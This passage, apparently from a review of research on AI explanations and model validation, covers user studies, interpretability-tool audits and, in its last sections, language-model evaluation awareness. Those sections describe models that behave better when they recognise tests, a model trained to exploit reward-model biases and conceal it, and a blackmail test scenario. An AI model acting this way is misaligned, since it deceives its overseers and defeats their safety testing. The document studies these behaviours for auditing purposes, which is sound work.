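The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small. A more serious limitation is that all participants judged the same faulty model. The experiment shows that explanations can make people more likely to reject a faulty model, but it did not test whether they also make people more likely to reject a sound one. If seeing explanations made participants suspicious of any model, the result would have been the same.

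In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling software that identifies dog breeds. The models they tested included a sound one. For each model, participants saw photographs, predictions and attributions, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for sale.

| Attribution method | Median rating, sound model | Median rating, shortcut model |
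|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

With gradients and SmoothGrad, people rated the shortcut model lower, although some still recommended it. With integrated gradients, the median ratings were the same. Most participants noticed that the attributions for the shortcut model did not highlight what they expected, but they did not firmly reject the model.

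Participants did firmly reject models with other faults, such as one trained on wrong labels and one whose top layer the researchers had reset to random values, but mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied on the predictions because people who know dogs can check a breed label themselves. Shortcuts are harder to detect because the predictions look right, which leaves the explanation as the main clue. All the participants saw attributions, so the study does not show how they would have rated the models without them. The later planted-shortcut study did include people who saw no explanations. In that study, only participants who had been warned about shortcuts and used TCAV clearly rejected the faulty model.

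A validator may also need to predict how a model will behave in untested conditions. In their second task, Im and colleagues asked participants whether blurring part of a photograph would change a network's answer. People without maps were right 57% of the time. The other groups scored between 54% and 68%, and again no difference was significant. The maps may have distracted people from a simple pattern. Among participants without maps, 83% noted that the answer stayed the same when the network had found no bus or train in the original image, compared with 13% of those with SmoothGrad or GradCAM maps.

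The evidence for explanations is most favourable when people are deciding whether to approve a model, but it is limited. Explanations can help people reject a model when its fault is easy to see in a picture and they have some reason to look for it. The experiments are small and old, and they do not show that explanations help validators find unexpected faults without also making them reject more models that are sound.

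### Accepting or overriding one prediction

Experiments on individual predictions have involved far more people. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which 1,058 online participants guessed people's ages from photographs. Some guessed alone, some saw a network's prediction, and some saw both the prediction and a saliency map. Every prediction came from the same network, but there were three kinds of map. One correctly showed what influenced that network, another came from a second network that relied on the brightness of the background, and the third highlighted random areas away from the face.

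| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and correct map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and map from the shortcut network | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 |

Seeing the prediction helped, but none of the maps made a significant further difference. The trial had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year, so a large benefit is unlikely. Giving the network a name, Pat, and a picture led to an average error of 8.0 years, the same as showing the correct map did.

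The faulty maps did not significantly reduce trust either, which Chu and colleagues measured by how close people's guesses were to the predictions. Participants rated how understandable and reasonable the explanations seemed on a scale of 1 to 7, giving the correct maps 5.37 and the random ones 4.71. These results are worrying if people are supposed to notice bad explanations. However, the predictions were equally good whichever map accompanied them, so participants lost nothing by ignoring a faulty map and following the prediction.

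Studying professionals as they do their own work is a more realistic test. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) studied three fraud analysts who reviewed real purchases for an online retailer. The retailer's model gave each purchase a risk score, and the analysts could approve the purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. The researchers assigned 500 purchases to each condition and measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned.

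| Information shown | Revenue lost | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

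The risk score made the analysts much faster. None of the three attribution methods significantly reduced the losses, and the two designed for models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, significantly slowed the analysts down. Yet the analysts were more likely to say they were sure of their decisions when they had explanations.

Three analysts is a very small sample, though no others were available for this work. They went through the conditions in a fixed order: data alone, then the score, then explanations. Practice should have made them faster, so their slowdown when the explanations appeared is fairly convincing evidence that the explanations caused it. The comparison between real and random explanations is less convincing, because the random ones came near the end, when the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful highlights.

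The most recent synthesis, Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, reaches a similar result across many more people. Haag combined 33 studies in which people made right-or-wrong decisions, and measured effects by the *standardised mean difference*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. AI predictions with explanations improved performance by 0.52 compared with no help, and by 0.09 compared with AI predictions alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

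If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.09 means that the average person who sees explanations does better than about 54% of those who see only predictions. If individual accuracies had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the gain would be less than one point. The true effect may be even smaller. In the 17 studies that Haag rated at low risk of bias, the effect was 0.05 and not statistically distinguishable from zero, while in the four at high risk it was 0.28.

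Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactual explanations and explanations that show similar past cases. Individual experiments sometimes favour one type. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments by Chen and colleagues, one with tabular data and one with text, in which only examples of similar cases improved performance. These results justify testing examples in similar tasks, but Haag's average for example-based explanations was only 0.07.

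Explanations of individual predictions are therefore unlikely to make people's decisions much more accurate on average in tasks like those Haag reviewed. This conclusion does not cover approving models or choosing between them, because Haag measured the accuracy of people's decisions about individual cases and excluded studies in which people predicted a model's output. A bank may also have to explain to an applicant why it refused a loan, even if the explanation does not make its loan officers more accurate.

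### Why the results differ

Researchers sometimes credit explanations with help that came from the model's predictions. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite a study in which five anaesthetists were better at identifying patients at risk of low blood oxygen when they had a model and its explanations than when they relied on their own knowledge. Nobody tested them with the model's predictions alone. Leaving out that comparison can be very misleading, since Haag found that the effect was nearly six times as large when the comparison group had no AI help.

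Laboratory tasks can also differ from real ones in ways that change the result. An earlier study with the same fraud analysts had found that explanations improved accuracy. That study used a sample chosen so that half the purchases were fraudulent, whereas the real rate was about 15%. It also counted all errors equally, and analysts could not refer doubtful cases to a senior colleague. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all three conditions and found no benefit from explanations. Because they made these changes together and also used more purchases, the comparison does not show which change was responsible.

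The result of an evaluation can depend heavily on whether it counts errors equally or by what they cost. When Amarasinghe and colleagues added the risk score to the purchase data, the analysts' accuracy rose from 77% to 82%, but revenue losses did not fall appreciably. The analysts were mainly declining fewer honest customers. They still approved about as many fraudulent purchases, and those errors cost the retailer more than declining an honest customer did.

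Explanations also look more useful when people already know about the fault. Nearly half the participants in the husky experiment had already thought of the snow, and anyone can see that it isn't part of a wolf. The warning in the planted-shortcut study had a similar effect because it told people what kind of fault to look for. But a validator looking at a chest X-ray may have no idea that the position of a shoulder matters.

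Explanations can also raise confidence regardless of their quality. In a study of deception detection, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Lai and Tan highlighted words in a text to explain a model's verdict. People followed the model's predictions more often when they saw highlighted words, even randomly chosen ones. By contrast, random explanations left the fraud analysts about as confident as the risk score alone did. Real explanations made the analysts more confident, but their decisions were no better.

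An explanation can help a doctor decide whether to override a prediction only if it looks different when the prediction is wrong and the doctor knows enough to see why. If the explanations for a model's right and wrong predictions all correctly show that it relied on the patient's age and temperature, they are faithful but do not help the doctor tell which predictions are wrong.

### Measuring usefulness

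Many studies ask people whether they trust a model more after seeing an explanation. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust. Explainability would therefore account for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.19² ≈ 0.04). Sixty of the studies used surveys and questionnaires.

If explanations raised trust in faulty and sound models alike, the correlation between explanations and trust would rise, but people would make worse decisions. Atf and Lewis recommend that designers focus on making systems trustworthy, even if users do not trust them immediately.

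Amarasinghe and colleagues advise testing explanations on the real task, with real data and the people who normally do the work, and measuring the results against the organisation's goals. Their study also shows the value of two comparison groups, one that sees predictions without explanations and one that sees meaningless explanations. If meaningless explanations help as much as real ones, the benefit does not come from the explanations' content.

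A test of approval decisions should include sound models as well as faulty ones. Suppose reviewers without explanations reject 50% of shortcut models and 15% of sound ones, and explanations raise these figures to 60% and 30%. A study that tested only shortcut models would report an improvement. But at the earlier costs of $300,000 for a wrong approval and $100,000 for a wrong rejection, mistakes on 1,000 models, 200 of them shortcut models, would cost $42 million without explanations and $48 million with them.

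Another way to measure usefulness is to ask people to predict what the model will do. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) used this method with 242 participants on a new version of the husky-and-wolf task. In each of three rounds, they studied five of a classifier's decisions and then predicted its answers to seven new photographs. The researchers chose the examples so that the classifier got half of them wrong, which meant people could not succeed just by recognising the animal. This method measures whether someone has learned how the model behaves, which is close to what a validator needs, but not whether they would then make the right decision about deploying it. In the bus-and-train experiment, better descriptions of a network did not lead to significantly better choices.

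An organisation that wants to help people decide when to override a prediction should also compare explanations with simpler aids. In the age-guessing trial, showing a range of likely ages instead of a single figure reduced the average error to 8.0 years, as the correct saliency map did. CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), a research group's summary of its own user study, reports that showing an AI system's confidence can guide how much people rely on the system. The group warns that these cues need careful calibration, because high confidence in a wrong prediction would lead people to accept it.

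## Whether trust requires looking inside a model

Explanations did little to improve people's decisions in most of those experiments, which raises the question of whether a validator needs to know how a model works. Shen argues that people can judge a model by running it, and that understanding its inner workings is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Many organisations disagree, and Shen quotes NIST, Google and an editorial in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, all of which treat interpretability or explainability as necessary or crucial for trust in AI. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) similarly argue in *Interpretability as Alignment* that a developer cannot make a large language model safe without internal transparency.

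### Shen's ladder of access

Shen ranks people's access to a model on four levels:

| Level | What the person can do | What the person can find out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because they do not know the model exists | Nothing |
| 1 | Run the model to a limited extent | Examples of its inputs and outputs |
| 2 | Run the model at will, without seeing inside | How it performs on any task and any data |
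| 3 | Run the model at will and understand its inner workings | What it has learned and how it reaches its decisions |

A loan applicant who does not know that a model scored her is at level 0. A researcher who uses another group's model through a website that limits the number of requests is at level 1. The pneumonia researchers had white-box access to their networks but could not tell what the networks had learned, so they were at level 2, because level 3 requires more than access. Shen adds that a post hoc explanation provides level 3 insight only if it is accurate.

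Shen argues that level 2 is sufficient because a model is a fixed function of its input, every contract concerns which outputs the model gives for which inputs, and anyone who can run the model at will can sample that behaviour. He concludes that running the model can provide all the evidence needed to estimate whether it will keep its contract. He points out that doctors already trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that heart patients who receive a pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first but gradually learn to trust the device.

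Shen's claim that interpretability is not sufficient for trust concerns someone who understands a model but cannot run it. Programmers may trust a short program after reading it, but they test long ones. Drugs likewise have to go through trials even when their mechanisms look promising. Shen limits the claim to "many real problems", though his title does not, and admits that people are rarely in this position, because anyone who can read a model can almost always run it. The claim is still a useful warning against approving a model just because its reasoning looks right.

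His claim that level 2 is necessary needs more qualification. A patient cannot run her pacemaker at will, so she relies on people who tested it. Somebody usually has to run the model, but it doesn't have to be the person who trusts it. If the model is very simple, such as a risk score that adds up ten numbers, a doctor can work out its answers on paper from the formula alone.

### Testing the premises

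The premise that a model is a fixed function holds if "input" includes everything that affects the output, such as a chatbot's record of earlier conversations. It fails when a supplier replaces the model, as Epic did with its sepsis model, and the old test results then describe a different function. But an inspection of the old model's inner workings would be just as out of date, so model replacement is not a reason to prefer interpretability to testing.

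Some contracts seem to concern a model's reasons rather than its behaviour. Under the American Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must identify the main factors behind the decision. Shen accepts that explanations are essential where the law requires them. But a lender could often find those factors at level 2, by changing entries in the application and rerunning the model.

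Sengupta and colleagues raise a different worry, that training a language model to give acceptable answers may leave unsafe or deceptive reasoning intact. Such reasoning would do harm only if it affected outputs, and the danger is that it will do so in conditions nobody has tested. The problem is therefore that tests sample only some of the conditions in which a model might be used.

Shen's argument is weakest on sampling, because a tester can run a model on any input but not on every input. By the rule of three, even a long run of successes in random tests cannot rule out rare failures. A language model that recognises tests is still a fixed function, but the tester's sample does not represent the inputs the model receives in use.

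Evidence from inside a model can sometimes cover every possible input. If a logistic regression has a negative weight on asthma, then having asthma lowers a patient's predicted risk, whatever else is in the record. The robustness proofs of Leino and colleagues likewise cover every permitted change to an image. Test runs cannot establish such claims when there are too many possible inputs to try.

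Neither running a model nor looking inside it shows whether its answers are right. Even full access to the pneumonia network could not have revealed how asthmatics fare at home, because the hospital records did not cover such cases.

Shen concedes that level 2 may be sufficient only in principle, and that judging a model this way can take enormous effort. He grants that interpretability has several practical advantages. It needs less data, for example. Someone who knows that an image model uses spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, as one he mentions did, can predict that it will fail on sauce without a spoon before finding such a photograph. Interpretability also helps when the contract is vague, since a person may see that a model is unfair before they can say which definition of fairness it violates.

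He thinks it is most useful for finding faults. One piece of bad reasoning shows where a model will probably fail, but even dozens of sensible-looking features do not show that it will succeed. This is a good reason to look inside a model even when its test results are excellent, provided the method is accurate.

### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of adding explanations to black boxes. She wrote that "explanations must be wrong" because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model. If a short list of rules reproduces a black box's decisions for 95 of 100 loan applicants, it misdescribes the decisions about the other five, and an applicant cannot tell whether she is one of those five.

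It is too strong to call every explanation wrong, because some correctly answer a narrower question. A gradient, for example, can give the exact rate at which the output responds to a small change in one feature. But it describes the model only near one input, and the fault may lie elsewhere. With a readable model, people can find faults they hadn't thought to look for, as they did with the asthma rule.

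Rudin's advice is easier to follow if readable models are accurate enough. Shen, citing her, accepts that they are not necessarily weaker than black boxes and can be useful for important tasks such as predicting whether offenders will commit more crimes. The pneumonia data also support this. The readable model of 2015 improved on logistic regression by nearly as much as the neural networks had in the 1990s on the larger dataset.

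Shen replies that a black box is more trustworthy than a readable model if it clearly keeps its contract better. This is true, but test accuracy alone may not show clearly which model does. A small advantage in accuracy is worth giving up if the readable model lets doctors find a fault like the asthma rule, which the test score did not reveal. It is less clear that a large advantage is worth giving up, because the less accurate model's extra errors would also harm patients.

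Readable models can also lead people to rely on them too much. Shen cites experiments in which people relied more on transparent models than on black boxes, even when the transparent models performed worse, and were less able to correct the models' mistakes. A hospital that chooses a readable model therefore still has to test it.

The main limit on Rudin's advice is that a good readable model is not always available. Shen noted in 2022 that on many important tasks, including some involving images and text, no transparent model had matched the best black boxes. Sengupta and colleagues would like developers to build language models from separate parts that auditors can inspect, but they accept that this would reduce capability somewhat, and they report no experiments. If no readable model can do the job, an organisation has to choose between a black box and no model. If it considers the black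 box, it needs to know how much the available tools for looking inside can add to ordinary questioning.

### What looking inside added in Pando

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this on 720 small language models that they had trained to follow hidden rules. They started from Gemma 2, a model with about two billion parameters. Each model answered one type of yes-or-no question: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violated policy. Every case had ten entries, such as a car's price, colour and year. The hidden rule was a decision tree that used one to four of them. A simple rule might be to buy any car made in 2010 or earlier.

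The researchers also controlled what the models wrote about their own decisions. They trained some to give the true reason after each answer, some to give a false reason based on entries the rule did not use, and some to give no reason. They did this to avoid what they call the *elicitation confounder*. If a model will describe its rule when asked, a study without this control could credit an internal tool with revealing something an auditor could have learned by asking.

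They express the point as a limit on how much a tool can help:

best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(½ I)

Here, I is the information that the tool's output provides about the model's answer to a new case, beyond what the auditor already knows from the case, the earlier questions and answers, and the model's explanation. If I is zero, the tool cannot improve the best possible prediction. But a real auditor may fall well short of this, so a tool could still help by drawing attention to something the auditor had overlooked.

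The auditor in the experiment was a language model. It received ten randomly chosen cases with the audited model's answers, sometimes with one more source of information, and wrote down the rule it inferred. A second language model applied that rule to 90 new cases. The table shows how often its predictions matched the audited model's answers.

| Information beyond the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
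|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

*Relevance patching* is a refinement of gradients that passes credit for the output back through the network. The *logit lens* translates the activity in each layer into words. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Circuit tracing* maps how these features influence one another and the output.

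When the models explained themselves truthfully, reading their explanations worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they gave false explanations or none, the two gradient methods improved accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points, and the other tools made no reliable difference. The 90% confidence intervals extend about 2 points either way, so the intervals for ordinary gradients overlap with those for the ten answers alone. The evidence for relevance patching is stronger.

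Zhong and colleagues investigated why most of the tools failed, using 80 of the car-buying models. They measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores was explained by whether the hidden rule used the entry being scored. The figure was 56% for relevance patching, 19% for ordinary gradients, and only about 2% for the logit lens. The logit lens scores depended mainly on which entry was being scored, as they would if the tool always scored price highly whether or not the rule used it. A tool can therefore describe accurately what a model represents without showing what the model's decision depends on.

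Even the successful tools were better for finding the relevant entries than for recovering the whole rule. For models that gave no explanation, relevance patching raised the auditor's score for naming the right entries from 62 to 78 out of 100, but accuracy rose by less than 5 points because the auditor still had to guess the exact thresholds. For rules that used four entries, accuracy was only 57–61% with every method. This is close to guessing, because always choosing a model's most common answer could be right up to 60% of the time.

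Looking inside the model helped most when the auditor had little other evidence. With three answers instead of ten, relevance patching led by about 10 points when explanations were absent or false, and the gap narrowed as the number of answers grew. This supports Shen's view that internal evidence reduces the amount of data needed. His broader case gets some support from a simple program that used only the ten answers but assumed that the rule was a decision tree. It was right 77.1% of the time for models without explanations and 78.5% for those with false ones. This was about as accurate as the gradient methods, so knowing the form of the rule helped nearly as much as seeing inside the model.

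### What Pando leaves open

The auditor in Pando had less access than Shen's level 2, because it was given ten randomly chosen cases and could not run the models at will. An auditor who could choose the cases might change one entry at a time to find which ones matter. If the rule depended on a single price threshold between $5,000 and $100,000, testing 17 well-chosen prices would locate it to the dollar, because each answer halves the remaining range. The advantage of the gradient methods might shrink or disappear against such an auditor.

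The auditors who received an internal tool's output did not also see the model's own explanation. The results for truthful models therefore compare one with the other, and do not show whether a tool helps an auditor who has already read a true explanation.

The setting also made the tools' task easier in some ways. Every relevant entry had a name and appeared in the question, whereas a large language model may respond to something that no single word expresses. Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool that fails in such simple conditions is unlikely to succeed in harder ones. This is reasonable if the small models resemble ordinary ones, but *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do.

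Wang and colleagues examined 80 of the car-buying models and found that training had damaged their general abilities. In ordinary conversation, the models scored about 86% as high as the original Gemma model, and another language model could often tell their written reasoning from Gemma's. Wang and colleagues then installed the same rules by a gentler method. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the damage caused some of the tool's poor results in Pando.

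Zhong and colleagues also found that Pando's procedure can give very different results when repeated. In five runs using relevance patching on the same model, the auditor proposed rules with accuracies between 47% and 87%. Their averages over hundreds of models smooth out much of this variation, but a validator with one model to approve would face all of it.

### An audit of clinical models

Wang and colleagues ran a more realistic test with a larger language model, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They trained copies of it to answer multiple-choice medical questions with one of three biases: favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. The training covered only the answers, so it didn't teach the models to state or hide the bias in their written reasoning. In 163 models, the bias was strong enough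 and limited enough to the intended patients to be worth auditing.

The auditor, again a language model, knew only that the model might be biased. It started with ten of the model's answers and had 15 turns in which to ask questions, including medical cases of its own invention. In some audits it could also spend turns on one of three internal tools:

- A sparse autoencoder, with descriptions of its features drawn from clinical notes.
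- The *Jacobian lens*, which lists words that the activity in a layer makes the model more likely to produce.
- *Honesty steering*, which alters the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers.

Another language model scored the auditor's final description of the bias from 1 to 5.

The race bias was the easiest to find and the age bias the hardest. Success without internal tools closely followed how often the models' written reasoning gave the bias away:

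| Bias | Models | Biased answers whose reasoning used the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 61 | 79% |
| Gender | 59 | 44% |
| Age | 43 | 9% |

All three internal tools helped with the race bias. In one audit of a race-biased model, the Jacobian lens listed "Asians" and "ethnicity" alongside "dosage" and "minimal", and the auditor's score rose from 3.44 to 4.44. But honesty steering lowered the average score by 0.21 points on the age bias, where the auditor most needed help. In one case, the steered model mentioned lithium, a drug that wasn't in the patient's description. The auditor took this as a clue and never tested whether age mattered, and its score fell from 3.11 to 1.

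These tools therefore helped most with the bias that the models usually stated openly. This need not contradict Pando, where internal evidence was useful because explanations were missing or false. The two methods that worked in Pando were both based on gradients, and Wang and colleagues tested neither in the clinical audit. Their results show that the three tools they tried could not replace a missing explanation.

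They also leave open how much careful questioning could have achieved. Without internal tools, the auditor used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns. It could have exposed even the age bias with a direct test if it had thought of age. To count as biased, a model had to choose the aggressive treatment for at least 60% of young patients and no more than 30% of others. With 50 patients in each group, that means at least 30 young patients and at most 15 others.

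### When internal evidence adds something

If a tester already suspects a fault and can reproduce the conditions in which it appears, running the model is usually the better test. Internal evidence is most useful earlier, when nobody knows which of many features to vary. A tool that narrows ten entries to three, or hundreds of possible biases to a few, makes direct testing practical. This matters most when each run takes a lot of time or compute, or when the model's own explanations are unreliable.

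The tool must also detect what the model's decisions depend on. In Pando only the gradient methods did this well, and their success with small models and simple rules does not guarantee success with larger ones. Sengupta and colleagues, who want to require internal transparency, acknowledge that detailed analysis of a model's components does not yet scale to the most advanced models. They also cite research suggesting that several accounts of a model's inner workings may fit the same behaviour. An organisation that wants to rely on a tool should therefore first try it on models similar to its own, with and without planted faults, as in the planted-shortcut study.

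Internal evidence can replace further testing only when it supports a conclusion about every relevant input, as a mathematical proof or a simple, readable model can. The tools in Pando and the clinical audit produced only clues, which an auditor could check by running the model on new cases. If a tool points to behaviour that would appear only in conditions nobody can reproduce, the validator cannot run that check and has to decide how far to rely on the tool from its record on models whose faults were already known.

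## How evidence from inside language models enters release decisions

Before releasing a large language model, a developer tests it for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving users or getting around security restrictions. Many of these tests put the model in an invented situation and record what it does. A capable model can often distinguish such a situation from ordinary use, and it may behave better in the test than elsewhere. Some developers therefore look for signs of this recognition in the model's internal activity. They publish the results in a *system card*, a document describing how they tested the model.

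### What a recognised test is worth

*Evaluation awareness* is a language model's recognition that somebody is testing it. The model may state this in its answer or in the reasoning it writes beforehand, or the only sign may be in its internal activity. The term implies only that the model represents tests differently from other requests, not that it has suspicions as a person does.

Evaluation awareness undermines the main condition for relying on a test score, which is that cases in use follow the same distribution as the test cases. Test prompts often contain cues that real requests lack, such as a multiple-choice format or a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave. A model's good behaviour can depend on those cues, much as the COVID-19 networks' answers depended on the lettering in X-rays. More tests of the same kind do not help, because they contain the same cues.

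The rule of three shows how much evidence a developer can lose. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and recognises a share r of n tests. Only the other tests provide evidence about its behaviour in use. If it passes all n, the upper 95% limit on its failure rate in use is about:

3 / ((1 − r) × n)

With no failures in 3,000 tests, the upper limit on a model's failure rate is 0.1% if it recognises none of them as tests and 1% if it recognises 90%. If it recognises them all, the results set no limit.

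In the worst case, a model that recognises a test changes its behaviour, but it may also behave as usual. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls behaving as usual *evaluation invariance*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asks for this in the principles it has written for them. A developer therefore needs to know both how often a model recognises tests and how much this changes its behaviour.

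Bad results lose less of their value than good ones. A model that breaks out of a restricted test environment has shown that it can do so and that it will under some conditions. The developer might reply that the model treated the exercise as a game, but would need evidence for that.

### Reading and changing internal activity

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called an *activation*. The methods below all start from activations.

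The simplest tool for examining a model's internals is a *probe*. To build one for evaluation awareness, researchers collect activations from prompts that describe a test and from similar prompts that do not. They fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups, then apply it to activations from new conversations. A high score shows that the activations contain information about testing, but the model may not use that information.

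A sparse autoencoder breaks each of a model's activations into features from a large fixed set, so researchers do not have to choose in advance which concept to look for. They look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and give the feature a label, such as "fictional scenario". An auditor can then check which labelled features are active when the model makes a decision. The labels may be wrong, and the set may lack a feature for the concept that matters.

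Researchers can test whether a representation affects behaviour by suppressing it. To find a direction associated with testing, they run the model on a prompt stating that it is being tested and on a matched prompt without that statement, then subtract the second set of activations from the first. They then rerun the safety tests while pushing the model's activations the opposite way. If the model misbehaves more often, its awareness of the test may have been preventing some misbehaviour. But any disturbance to the activations might have the same effect, so researchers also need to suppress directions unrelated to testing for comparison.

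*Natural language autoencoders* turn activations into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the method, which they developed at Anthropic. It uses two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation h and writes a description z. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average error:

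average of ‖h − reconstruction from z‖²

If the description leaves out something important about the activation, the reconstructor should do worse. Nobody has to know the correct description, because the reconstruction can be compared with the original activation.

Training has two stages. Copies of the model produce nonsense at first, so in the first stage the researchers have another Claude model summarise many passages of text. They then teach the verbaliser to produce each summary from the matching activation, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. In the second stage, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and the training program rewards those from which the reconstructor recovers the activation with less error. The reconstructor also learns to recover activations from the descriptions more accurately. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from writing unreadable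 text.

The researchers measure success by the *fraction of variance explained*. To calculate it, they divide the reconstructor's average error by the error from always guessing the mean activation, then subtract the result from 1. If these errors are 0.15 and 0.5, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The first stage typically reached 0.3–0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6–0.8.

### Are the descriptions true?

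Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a true description, because the two models could develop a private code in which a sentence about kings stood for something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

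The descriptions nevertheless contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims were more often true when they concerned a passage's general theme rather than its details, and when they recurred over several tokens rather than appearing once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. The researchers could check these claims against the passages, but they had no such check for the claims an auditor cares about, which concern what the model was "thinking".

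Researchers can partly check a description by changing it and observing the effect. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They put both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", but only about half the attempts worked as intended, and some of the verses were odd.

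To test whether the method detects evaluation awareness, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a language model grade the descriptions. They counted a response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. They then compared situations in which awareness ought to differ:

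- On 10 of 16 evaluations, the method flagged more than 5% of responses. In seven of those ten, the model never said that it was in a test. Among 50 real coding sessions, the method flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.
- Pushing the activations towards or away from the testing direction raised or lowered the measured awareness in all six evaluations tried.
- Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it the same.

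The comparison with real sessions is imprecise, because two flags in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to nearly 14%. An evaluation with a rate just above 5% may therefore not differ from ordinary use. Rare errors also add up, because a flag on any of 50 tokens counts. If the method wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would flag about 5% of responses. The second result partly follows from the set-up, because a tool that reads activations should react when somebody adds a testing direction to them. The realism test avoids this problem, but several of its differences were within the noise.

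The method can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In one evaluation, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The model expressed awareness of being tested in more responses than the method detected. Even tokens next to an explicit statement about testing had descriptions that did not mention testing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model takes a situation to be a test.

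### The auditing benchmark

In the researchers' most demanding test, a language model acting as an auditor had to find the cause of a fault that other researchers had planted in a small Claude model. They had given the small model invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in *reward models*, the programs that score answers during training. One alleged bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal this. To succeed, the auditor had to find that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases, not just notice that it added chocolate to recipes.

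Auditors with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without seeing any of the target model's training data. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found it described in the autoencoder's output as a known reward-model bias. The autoencoder also helped auditors who could search all the training data. It didn't help those who could search only the early training data, because they could find the invented study with a simple search. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any condition.

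This is better evidence of usefulness than a plausible description, because the researchers knew the right answer, but it concerns a single planted fault. The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of biased behaviours auditors found, and one trained at a later layer did not reveal the reward-model concept. An auditor of a new model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers had also extended an earlier grading rule to credit evidence from inside the model, after finding that the old rule undervalued it. The change is defensible, but it favours methods that supply such evidence.

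It is also impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens with this method, because each description takes about 500 tokens to write. Auditors have to choose which tokens to read, and may miss important ones.

### From Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos Preview

Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an early example of a release assessment that used evidence from inside the model. In an automated audit, the model's output raised the possibility that it was in a test in about 13% of transcripts. When researchers suppressed internal representations linked to testing, misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour contrary to what developers and users intend, increased in some tests. The model's good behaviour had therefore depended partly on recognising the tests. Anthropic still released the model and described it as its most aligned yet.

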